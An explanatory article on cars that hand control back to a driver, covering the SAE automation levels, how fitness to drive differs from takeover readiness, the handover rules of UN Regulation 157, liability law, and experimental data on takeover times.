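# Conversational agents as driver assistants: judging fitness to drive and asking the driver to take over

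## What the car, the driver and the talking assistant each do

Some cars can drive themselves for part of a journey and then need a person to take the wheel again. Suppose one of them is taking its owner home along a motorway. She has had nothing to do for forty minutes, and her eyes are closing for a second or two at a time. Ahead, a road crew has laid cones across the old lane markings, and the steering software cannot detect where the lane goes. A chime and a dashboard message signal her to take over. The car can keep driving itself for perhaps ten more seconds.

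Whether she gets through the cones depends on things the chime cannot determine, such as how fully she wakes or whether she had a drink at lunch. One proposal is to let the car talk to her. A conversational agent is software that talks with the driver, ranging from systems with a few scripted prompts to the large language models that carmakers have begun to install. It might find out how alert she is and explain what is coming, but the conversation might also use up the seconds she needs to respond. Much depends on what the car can do without her, which engineers usually describe on a scale of six levels.

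### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, defines the levels of driving automation in its document J3016. The current version, which SAE issues jointly with the standards body ISO, is *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which means steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination.

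| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who copes when the system cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Gives warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver, throughout | Driver, at once |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | Car | Driver, on request |
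| 4, high automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | Car | Car |
| 5, full automation | Does all the driving everywhere | Car | Car |

An automation level applies to the feature in use, so one car can run at Level 3 in a motorway jam, Level 2 once traffic speeds up and Level 0 on its owner's street. The level also describes the role the design gives the person, regardless of what the person does, so someone who negligently stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver.

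People most often misjudge Level 2 because it can feel like being a passenger. The car holds its lane and its distance, and some versions let the driver take their hands off the wheel. But according to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), "You must constantly supervise these support features". A Level 2 feature detects and responds to only some of what happens on the road, so it may miss a hazard and give no warning. In *Levels of Automation*, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as "System drives, you must be available to take over upon request".

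At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road to read or watch a film, but she must resume control when the car issues a takeover request. (SAE calls this a "request to intervene"; UN rules call it a "transition demand".) An earlier edition of the standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2018), uses a fire alarm to explain the difference between watching and being reachable: a person can notice the alarm without having monitored it. A Level 3 system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The time between the request and the moment the car can no longer cope is the time budget, and the time the driver needs to resume control is the takeover time. The arrangement works as long as the takeover time is no longer than the time budget.

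If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop. SAE's taxonomy requires less of a Level 3 car than a buyer might expect. The car may be able to pull onto a clear hard shoulder but have no equivalent where the road lacks one, and that gap is what separates it from Level 4. If the driver remains unresponsive for a long time, the 2021 text describes a cruder measure, a controlled stop along the car's existing path. UN Regulation 157, the subject of the next section, sets legal duties for this period.

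In practice, the line between the levels can blur. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight professional Dutch driving assessors into real traffic jams in a Wizard of Oz car, in which a hidden person did the driving. The researchers told the assessors that they could take their eyes off the road, but they mostly kept watching it. This is weak evidence about ordinary owners, because the assessors were experts on a single drive, thinking aloud beside an experimenter. Owners may behave quite differently after months of use. The paper also lists conditions that end a Level 3 stretch under the current rules, including bad weather, tunnels, merges, nightfall and roadworks, so these cars routinely hand control back to the driver. Some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 offerings, partly because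 the permitted conditions are so narrow.

### Three systems behind one dashboard

Much confusion about "the car" comes from treating three systems as one. The driving automation monitors the road through cameras and often radar, and controls the steering, brakes and power. The driver monitoring system estimates where the driver is looking and how alert she is, usually with an infrared camera aimed at her face. Audi's version, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes it, uses a camera at the top of the instrument panel to analyse the driver's head position, head movement and blinking. The voice assistant has a microphone and a loudspeaker, and mostly handles navigation, calls and music.

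Driving automation, driver monitoring and voice assistants are usually separate products, and a car can have any one of them without the others. Many cars with a voice assistant have no automation beyond cruise control. The US National Transportation Safety Board found all three in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E when it investigated two fatal crashes. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), describes the driving automation, the driver-facing camera and the infotainment system as distinct systems. The investigators found shortcomings in the driving automation and the driver monitoring, and found that the infotainment system had distracted one of the drivers.

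The separation matters because a fluent voice gives the impression that a single system controls everything. Unless the manufacturer has connected the parts, the assistant has no data on the driver's eyelids or on whether the steering software can follow traffic cones. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that even in designs built around a language model, the part that talks may have no authority over the part that steers. Feng also raises the possibility that good route advice might lead people to trust the car with harder driving, but presents this as something to investigate. It is plausible enough that designers should take it seriously before there is evidence.

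### Fit to drive, ready to take over

Fitness to drive is whether a person can currently drive safely at all, given any effects of alcohol, drugs, fatigue or illness. Takeover readiness is whether they can resume driving within the seconds available. A sober, well-rested driver absorbed in a film is fit but not ready. A driver well over the legal alcohol limit who is sitting upright, with his hands on the wheel and his eyes on the road, looks ready and may take control within two seconds of the takeover chime, but he is not fit to drive.

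The two problems differ most clearly in how long the driver takes to recover. The European research project MEDIATOR included this in its driver model as "time to driver fitness", which Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR behind the scenes* defines as the time until a driver can again drive safely by hand. The man watching a film needs seconds, so a longer time budget solves the problem. The drunk man needs hours. A sleeping driver is closer to the drunk man. *Mediating between human driver and automation* (Christoph, Cleij and colleagues, 2019), a review for the same project, cites findings that reactions and visual search stay slower for about 10 to 30 minutes after waking. A driver woken with ten seconds left would therefore have to take over while still impaired.

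The literature does not follow this distinction consistently. van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025), in *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, count texting as a form of unfitness, while ISO (2020) lists drowsiness under readiness, along with sitting posture and mind wandering. This loose usage causes problems when somebody builds a detector. Rezaei and Azarmi (2025), in *Driver-Net*, trained a model on images from three cameras covering the driver's head, hands and posture in a simulator at the University of Leeds, and it classified readiness with up to 95.8% accuracy. That is a good result for readiness, but the inputs don't measure alcohol, so the model would presumably classify a drunk driver who sits upright as ready.

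Asking the driver also settles little. Feng imagines a car that comes upon unfamiliar roadworks and prompts its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The reply might mean that the driver has understood the scene, but it might equally be politeness or confidence that the car will manage. Looking at the road, understanding it, intending to act and being able to steer are separate, and Feng notes that they develop at different speeds.

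### When a takeover request makes sense

Van Nes and colleagues plot the driver's fitness against the automation's. If each is treated as either fit or unfit, their diagram gives four cases. An "unfit" driver here means, more narrowly, one impaired by alcohol, drugs, fatigue or illness.

| | Car able to continue | Car unable to continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver fit** | Either can drive; no request needed | Takeover request, if the time budget is long enough |
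| **Driver unfit** | Car keeps driving and keeps control | Stop, or get outside help |

When the driver is fit and the car can handle the road, a takeover request serves no safety purpose, though the driver may prefer to drive. When the driver is unfit and the car can handle the road, a request does harm because it moves control from the car, which can drive, to the driver, who cannot. In *Fit to drive?* (Photopoulos, 2019), Anna Anund of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute says her team wants to be sure "we don't give the control back to drivers that are not fit". When neither can drive, the driver cannot safely act on a request. A takeover request is useful only when the driver is fit and the car is nearing the end of the road it can handle, and even then the driver needs enough time to become ready. If she cannot get ready in the time available, the car has to stop,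 as it would if she were unfit.

A Level 3 car asks the driver to take over because of something on the road. Unless another system has checked whether the driver is fit to drive, traffic cones trigger the same chime for a rested driver as for a drunk one. SAE assumes only that the person is "receptive", which it defines as able to focus attention reliably in response to a stimulus, and a drunk driver may still hear the chime.

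Level 2 fits the table badly because a Level 2 car needs a person watching to be safe, so it can never safely continue on its own. An unfit driver using Level 2 is therefore in the bottom right-hand cell from the start, with or without roadworks. Christoph and colleagues concluded that a Level 2 car would probably have no safe-stop function either, so their proposed system would have to prompt the driver to pull over before she became unfit. However, some Level 2 cars do brake to a halt when the driver stops showing signs of supervising.

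The options left in the worst cell are poor. The car may stop on a hard shoulder, or at night in a live lane. In the two Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated, the cars that were struck had stopped in travel lanes for reasons unrelated to automation, and three of their drivers died. Outside help might be an emergency call or a remote operator, but it takes time to arrive, and the car has to be somewhere until then. Van Nes and colleagues agree that the car should come to a safe stop, but add that a standstill is not a satisfactory solution and that designers should keep the situation from arising.

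An early warning is sometimes possible, because roadworks are usually known in advance. According to a companion article, Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR behind the scenes* (2022), the project's software estimates a "time to automation unfitness" by matching the car's position to a digital map and to live traffic services, which often list roadworks. The driver in the opening scene could have been warned half an hour earlier, while she was still awake and there were still exits to take.

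The four cells simplify real driving. Fitness comes in degrees, and how much of it a driver needs depends on the situation, which is why van Nes and colleagues add the driving context as a third dimension. A tired driver who could manage an empty, straight motorway may not manage a lane shift between cones. Because the car reaches its limits where driving gets hard, it tends to hand over when the driver needs to be most fit.

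### Why supervising a car makes people sleepy

Christoph and colleagues divide driver fatigue by cause. Some comes from lack of sleep, long hours awake or the time of day, and some comes from a task that demands too much or too little. The loss of alertness from having too little to do is called passive fatigue, and supervising a car that drives itself is very likely to cause it. *Asleep at the automated wheel*, a study of long automated drives, found that drivers could not stay alert over extended periods without some other activity. Van Nes and colleagues explain this with a window of task load within which people perform well. People get bored and sleepy below the window and stressed above it. Automation can keep a driver below it for an hour and then suddenly push her above it when a chime signals her to take over.

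Researchers mostly measure sleepiness with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Christoph and colleagues describe self-ratings of this type as the most common indicator and probably the most trusted, and developers often use them as the correct answer when they train automatic detectors. But somebody has to ask for a self-rating, and the person answering is the one whose judgment is in doubt. In UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, a study by German insurers of 60 people aged 18 to 87, trained assessors rated the drivers' tiredness instead. Christoph and colleagues suggest that a car could ask the driver to rate her own fatigue when its sensors are uncertain. Software that talks could do this easily, but Feng notes that any such question also changes the attention it is meant to measure.

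When the car steers itself, a monitoring system also loses some of the best evidence of sleepiness, which is how the driver steers. A drowsy person steering by hand wanders in the lane and corrects late and hard. Christoph and colleagues judge eyelid measures, such as how long each blink lasts, to be the most promising objective substitute, but they caution that lighting and some glasses interfere and that people differ in how they normally blink.

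Activity relieves passive fatigue, but at Level 2 a second task that keeps the driver awake also takes her attention off the road she must watch. Level 3 permits the second task, but the task reduces her situation awareness, which is her grasp of what is around the car and what is about to happen. *When Context Dominates* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which a workload questionnaire, skin conductance and a measure of blood oxygen in the brain all suggested that passive monitoring is itself demanding. It may leave drivers less consistently ready to take over than a light, well-defined task would. This does not quite fit the idea that monitoring simply gives drivers too little to do, but on either account, a driver who only watches is poorly prepared to take over.

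Conversation is one candidate for that light task, but it can only relieve passive fatigue. Christoph and colleagues note that in the long run only sleep restores a sleep-deprived driver. Conversation also does not lower a driver's blood alcohol.

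## The international rule for cars that hand control back: UN Regulation 157

The SAE levels describe who does what but have no legal force. For a Level 3 car on a motorway, the main binding international text is UN Regulation 157, which governments adopted in Geneva in June 2020. It covers "automated lane keeping systems", which hold a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without input from the driver. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. Under a process called type approval, a national authority examines a car model before it goes on sale, and the other parties then accept the certificate.

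The original version covered speeds only up to 60 km/h, so on motorways it was useful mainly in traffic jams. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a history of the text on a website that tracks vehicle rules, dates the next major version to 4 January 2023. That version raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes. Negotiators have since agreed four supplements. Judging by the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022), these deal with matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, and do not change the handover rules. The thresholds below come from the consolidated text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023).

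### How the car decides that a driver is available

The system may run only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. While it runs, the car must keep checking that someone is in the driving seat, belted and available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a transition demand (a takeover request).

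Judging whether the driver is available takes more inference. The regulation gives examples of signals a carmaker can use: the driver touching a control that only the driver can reach, blinking, eye closure, and deliberate movements of the head or body. Unless at least two signals have each indicated within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car must treat the driver as unavailable and immediately give a "distinctive warning". It must give the same warning when it can measure fewer than two signals, as might happen if dark glasses block the camera's view of the driver's eyes. The warning continues until the driver responds appropriately. If it lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue the transition demand.

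The manufacturer chooses the signals and must justify the choice with evidence to the testing body that works for the approval authority. The manufacturer can be stricter than the minimum, because the regulation lets the system classify a driver as unavailable at any time, but it cannot extend the window beyond 30 seconds.

If a driver blinks, turns her head and immediately loses consciousness, the rule allows the car to take up to 30 seconds to give the warning and another 15 to demand that she take over. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 1.6 km in that time. The car is still driving, so the delay is not dangerous in itself, but it becomes a problem if the car reaches the end of the road it can handle during those 45 seconds.

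### From the demand to the standstill

Reasons for a transition demand include a missing driver, a system failure, the driver pressing the brake or accelerator, and events on the road. The regulation divides road events by whether the car has advance notice of them.

A planned event is one known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route. The car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching the event if nobody responds. An unplanned event is likely but unknown in advance, and the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. The regulation's examples include bad weather, a load falling from a lorry, missing lane markings and road construction. The roadworks in the opening scene can therefore count as unplanned, even though live traffic services often list them.

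The demand begins with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. It must show a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and the car must shut off any film or game on its own screens, though this doesn't affect the driver's phone. Within four seconds the demand must escalate and include a vibration or some other signal the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still. The regulation doesn't require speech, though a carmaker could presumably use a voice as part of the audible warning.

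The car must keep driving throughout this period. It may slow down but may not stop unless the situation requires it. If the driver does not take over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the demand, unless the system or the vehicle fails severely, in which case it may start the manoeuvre at once.

During the manoeuvre the car aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), with its hazard lights on. Its braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The table is calculated for a car that holds its speed for the full 10 seconds, then brakes steadily at the 4 m/s² limit.

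| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in the 10-second transition | 167 m | 361 m |
| Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total, from the start of the demand to standstill | 201 m | 524 m |
| Total time | 14 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Minimum distance at which the car must detect what is ahead | 46 m | 150 m |

A car doing 130 km/h towards a known motorway exit would therefore have to issue the demand at least half a kilometre before it. The bottom row matters more for an unplanned event. At 130 km/h the car covers 150 metres in just over four seconds, so it would reach an obstacle first detected at that distance long before the 10 seconds are up. The regulation requires the car itself to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed it is allowed to use. Braking at 4 m/s² would take 163 metres, which is too far. The required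 detection distances assume braking at 5 m/s², which stops the car in about 130 metres and leaves it roughly half a second to react.

This is a heavier duty than the fallback in the SAE taxonomy. The driver has 10 seconds to get ready, and the car must handle whatever happens in the meantime. The takeover experiments bear on whether 10 seconds is enough for a driver who has been watching a film.

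The regulation requires the car to stop in the place that reduces risk most "under the given circumstances". Depending on what the car can do, that may be anywhere from a hard shoulder to its own lane. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so it can often reach a shoulder. It should normally wait three seconds before starting to move across, and it may force an approaching vehicle to brake a little harder than in an ordinary lane change. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the line.

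A slower system may only be able to stop in its lane. If the lane markings are not visible, the car must follow "an appropriate trajectory" that takes account of the surrounding traffic and the road. This is demanding, since the car may be stopping because it cannot detect the lane. Once it has stopped, the hazard lights stay on, the system switches off, and the car must not move again without manual input. The driver can use the system again only after the next engine start.

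### Whether a drunk driver would pass

A driver well over the alcohol limit can meet Regulation 157's minimum criteria for switching the system on if he has fastened his belt, blinks and turns his head to look at the screen. If the car issued a transition demand half an hour later, he could respond by looking up and taking hold of the wheel.

Before the system switches off and hands back control, the car must confirm that the driver is attentive. Any one of three signs is enough. The driver can be looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or directing his head mainly towards the driving task. No step in the handover requires the car to estimate how much the driver has drunk or how well he can steer.

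The narrower reading of the rule is more natural, because the criteria for availability are all signs that the driver is present, awake and responsive, and the test for attentiveness concerns where the driver is looking. There is also a case for a stricter reading. The manufacturer must satisfy the testing body that the car can detect whether the driver "is available to take over the driving task", and must guard against "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Using the system to get home after drinking is among the most foreseeable kinds of misuse, so an approval authority could rely on those clauses to demand more.

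The sleepy owner in the opening scene would probably pass too, because she blinks and shifts in her seat between lapses, and the car needs to register each signal only once in 30 seconds. The car might catch her if its manufacturer set a strict test for eye closure. Europe's separate drowsiness rules also apply, but they require only a warning.

The regulation deals better with an unconscious driver than with a drunk one. The car stops if the driver doesn't respond to its demand to take over, but a drunk driver can respond and be given control. Ordinary cars also let drunk people drive, and the usual remedy is to prosecute the driver. A Level 3 car, however, may have been driving well until it handed over.

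### Which cars have used it

Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, issued the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. Mercedes sold the system in the S-Class and its electric counterpart, the EQS, at first with a limit of 60 km/h. According to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, it reached the United States in late 2023 and was the first of its kind there. American approval is separate because the United States is not a party to the agreement behind Regulation 157. Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h, but told Carscoops that the higher limit applied only in Germany and that American cars were still limited to 60 km/h.

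In January 2026 Mercedes shelved the system. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reported that the revised S-Class no longer offers Level 3. American buyers get a more capable form of Level 2, which the industry calls "Level 2++". Mercedes told WardsAuto that it was moving its engineers to a future Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph), the limit in Regulation 157. It is also testing a driverless Level 4 car on public roads in Abu Dhabi.

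Other launches have also been small. In 2021, before Mercedes, Honda began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a traffic-jam system that the Japanese government had approved under its own rules. In 2024, BMW introduced a system that works at up to 60 km/h in the 7 Series in Germany.

China is outside the 1958 agreement that Regulation 157 belongs to, so it approves such cars itself. In December 2025 its industry ministry gave conditional permits to two models, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. The Changan may drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on specified roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on specified roads in Beijing. The permits were for trials by designated operators, so they did not make Level 3 cars available to ordinary buyers.

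Moving from Level 3 to Level 2++ puts owners' cars under a different UN rule, Regulation 171, which governs driver assistance systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, with these systems "there is no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". In *UNECE talks could accelerate “Level 2++” driving in Europe*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objects that letting drivers take their hands off the wheel makes them overconfident, less attentive and slower to react, while they remain responsible for the outcome.

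### The broader regulation waiting to take effect

Regulation 157 covers lane-keeping systems on motorway-type roads. In June 2026 the same UN forum approved rules for automated driving in general, including cars with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules have two versions with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use international type approval. Countries write the other version, a Global Technical Regulation, into their own law, and it also suits places like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

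Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. Regulation 157 will remain, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under Regulation 185.

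Regulation 157 sets many requirements as fixed numbers, whereas the drafters of the new rules put more weight on each manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and its monitoring of cars in use, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Their approach gives carmakers more freedom and leaves more to the judgment of whoever assesses the safety case.

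*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, reports that the new rules separate features that need a "fallback user" from those that do not. If a feature needs one, the car must verify that this person is ready before transferring control. If the person is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", meaning a safe and controlled state.

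The readiness check described in the working papers appears to be another test of where people look. Canada, the Netherlands, the UK and the European Transport Safety Council proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that divides the area relevant to driving into the windscreen, the side windows, the mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, a user might need to have looked at one of these zones or several. This would be a better check of whether someone has taken in the scene than Regulation 157's single glance ahead, but it would do little to detect a drunk driver.

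The drafters also plan more work on the handover, including how a system deactivates and how a car moves from automated driving to assistance. Regulation 157 forbids an automatic switch to continuous assistance when the system shuts off, so the driver has to take over all the driving, except that the car may reduce its steering support gradually and emergency braking stays on.

In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council asked for changes to the new text, arguing that it does not clearly define when a deactivation begins (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They want it to state that telling the user to get ready does not start the procedure. A car could then give the driver early notice, such as a spoken message several minutes before roadworks, without starting the deactivation.

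### Who answers when nobody takes the wheel

Regulation 157 governs how cars are built and leaves blame to national law, but it does supply some of the evidence. Every approved car must carry a recorder that logs when the system switches on and off, each transition demand and its cause, and the start of any minimal risk manoeuvre. The clock must be accurate to within a second, and the record must preserve the order of events. An investigator can usually tell from this record whether the driver or the system was in control at the moment of impact. The minimum record does not include what the driver was doing before the demand, or whether she was fit to respond.

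Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended for these cars in 2017, anyone who switches on such a system and uses it as intended is still legally the driver, even while the car steers. She may turn her attention away from the road, but must stay alert enough to take over. She must take over without undue delay when the system requests it, or when she should recognise from obvious circumstances that the system can no longer cope. The Act does not define undue delay in seconds.

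Suppose she sleeps through the demand, the car stops in its lane and someone runs into it. The car's registered keeper is liable to the victims without any proof of fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The driver is also liable unless she can show that she was not at fault, which will be hard because sleeping breaks the duty to stay alert. The insurer may try to recover its money from the manufacturer if the system was defective. Victims are therefore fairly well protected, much more so than the driver, and the Act doubles the usual cap on compensation for death and injury when an automated system causes the damage.

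The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the objection to this kind of arrangement its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a person in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system, despite having had little real control over what happened. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the machines. A takeover request seems well suited to shifting blame in this way, because a car can drive itself for an hour, get into difficulty and sound a chime, after which the driver can be held responsible.

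Regulation 157 partly addresses Elish's objection. A car that complies with it must keep driving throughout the transition and deal with emergencies that arise during it, and it can delay the handover until an imminent collision risk has passed. Level 2 systems have no comparable duty, so the objection applies more strongly to them.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", the person in a position to control the vehicle while an approved system drives it. The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding or careless driving. A company, usually the manufacturer, answers to the regulator for how the system behaves. Under a 2018 law, the insurer first pays victims for injuries and damage, and can then claim against whoever was at fault. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme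 running in the second half of 2027.

This meets much of Elish's objection for the period when the car is driving, including the seconds after a request. But the immunity ends with the transition period, and the user-in-charge then has the responsibilities of a driver, whether or not she has touched the wheel. A user who sleeps through the demand may therefore be answerable for a car that has stopped in a live lane, although someone who had a stroke would have the ordinary defences of criminal law. As a safeguard, the Act makes approval depend on the system giving enough time and coping safely if nobody responds. The immunity does not cover being drunk, since the user-in-charge must be fit to drive from the outset. This requirement settles the legal position of the drunk man who answers the chime, but it does not stop the car from giving him control.

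A driver who responds promptly can also be worse off legally than one who ignores the chime. If she grabs the wheel after three seconds, she loses her immunity at that moment, perhaps before she has understood what is ahead, though she would have kept it until the period expired by doing nothing. A court could allow for how little time she had, but it would have to decide what a careful driver does in the first moments after looking up from a film. The best evidence on that comes from experiments.

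## Takeover experiments with alert, tired and drunk drivers

Researchers have often tested what drivers do in the first seconds after looking up from a film, nearly always in a driving simulator. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, and only five used a real car.

In the standard experiment, a volunteer sits at the wheel of a mock-up car while an automated system drives it along a simulated motorway. The experimenters give her another task, such as reading, watching a video or playing a game on a tablet. Then the car issues a takeover request, perhaps because the lane markings have run out or two crashed cars are blocking the lane. The experimenters set the time budget for taking over beforehand, often at seven seconds.

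The simulator records how fast the driver responds and how well she drives afterwards. Takeover time usually runs from the request to her first deliberate input, which many researchers define as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Takeover quality is harder to define. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and found 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out, with no agreed standard. Some researchers call a takeover good if the car never came close to hitting the obstacle, but others object that a driver can achieve this by braking abruptly. Two teams can therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar takeovers.

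### Hands first, understanding later

A driver can put her hands on the wheel in response to a takeover request without knowing anything about the road. But to choose between braking and changing lanes, she has to look up, find the obstacle, check the mirrors and judge whether there is a gap.

Liang and colleagues cite two experiments in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied between traffic situations. They take this to mean that the movement is largely reflexive, so they measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input. This affects comparisons between studies, because times measured to "hands on the wheel" will be shorter than times measured until the driver steers.

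However, Zhang and colleagues describe related work of their own in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the wheel than to notice and process the request, especially when their arms had far to travel. The two findings are probably compatible, because a driver with empty hands only has to think, while one holding a tablet has to put it down first.

Drivers make their first real input before they have full control of the car. In a simulator experiment with 16 people, researchers compared takeover requests given 50 seconds and 5 seconds ahead, then followed the drivers through a minute of manual driving. After the longer notice, drivers controlled their speed and distance better and were more aware of the traffic. Observations on public roads also fit a gradual return to control. *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (Pipkorn et al., 2023, cited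 by Feng) reports that drivers responded in a sequence of actions rather than a single switch from passenger to driver.

### How long alert drivers take

The average takeover time in the 129 studies was 2.72 seconds. This is the average of the mean times from 520 experimental conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers who had a 60-second countdown took over after about 20 seconds, while drivers who only had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds.

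Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to separate influences that tend to occur together. Their baseline is a common experimental situation in which a Level 3 car makes an audible request, the driver is looking at something other than the road but holding nothing, she does not have to allow for other traffic, and a collision is at most eight seconds away. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

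| Change to the baseline | Predicted average takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| The car is at Level 2, so the driver is supervising | 1.62 s |
| The request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| The driver must allow for other road users | 2.58 s |
| The request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency, typically 8 to 15 seconds to a collision | 2.75 s |
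| Low urgency, with no collision in prospect or at least 15 seconds to one | 3.43 s |

The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. For a driver who is holding a phone, has traffic around her and faces no immediate danger, the published coefficients give a takeover time of about 5.2 seconds, more than twice the baseline.

Age made no consistent difference, although some of the studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by getting less absorbed in the other task and taking over promptly even when there is no need to. Talking also seems to make little difference. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), summarized by Liang and colleagues, young drivers took over in an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone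 conversation changed the averages for young and old drivers by less than 0.4 seconds in either direction, which is mildly encouraging for conversational assistants.

Urgency has the largest effect in the table, and it makes all the other numbers harder to interpret. Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between being able to respond quickly and having a reason to. A driver with half a minute may reasonably finish her sentence, adjust her seat and look in the mirrors first. So a takeover time from an experiment with a seven-second budget mostly shows what people do under pressure, and one from a relaxed experiment does not show how long they need.

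Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. They first collected earlier results and found that the four most common time budgets, 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, had average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, respectively. In their own experiment, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car prompted them to resume control, as it might before a planned motorway exit. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers reading the newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

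That spread matters more for design than the average, because a time budget has to suit slow drivers too. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers clustered near the fast end and a few taking far longer. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread rise together (correlation 0.82), so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to widen the gap between typical and slow drivers.

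Takeovers in real cars look faster, but the data are hard to compare. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds. Such figures usually come from test drivers who are paid to watch the road, so they don't show that an owner watching a film would respond in about a second.

### How much time is enough

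Researchers who have tested fixed time budgets recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the observed takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds, from the recommended budgets. The remainder, which they call the takeover buffer, averaged 6.00 seconds. The driver uses it to steady the car and carry out whatever manoeuvre the road requires.

The two figures add up to 8.65 seconds, so the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157 look adequate for a typical driver in a typical experiment. The total is approximate because several underlying studies reported only a range of times, and the reviewers used the midpoint.

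In a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, also tabulated in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to make their first input, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a right-skewed log-normal distribution, about one such driver in a hundred would take more than 10 seconds, leaving no buffer. The drivers were under little time pressure, so some could presumably have responded faster. Even so, a rate of one in a hundred would affect many people if cars made such requests daily.

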